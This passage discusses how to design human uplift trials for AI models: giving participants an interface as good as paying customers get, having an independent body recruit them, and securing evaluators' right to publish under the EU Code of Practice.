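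The interface participants use to reach the model is easier to overlook. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a frustrating interface can discourage participants from using AI, and that missing tools can also lower their results. A developer could meet every requirement for the control group and still lower the measured uplift by giving the treatment group a clumsy chat window. The specification should therefore require an interface at least as good as the one paying customers get.

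Recruitment also needs an outside check. An independent organization could choose the sites and select participants at random from all eligible applicants. The EU Code already provides for independent external evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so one of them could recruit participants, run the trial and arrange the grading.

An evaluator is not fully independent when it needs the developer's money or permission to test an unreleased model. A contract signed before the trial could guarantee the evaluator's right to publish whatever it finds. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that such contracts can work, but whether an evaluator can get one depends on how much it relies on the developer.
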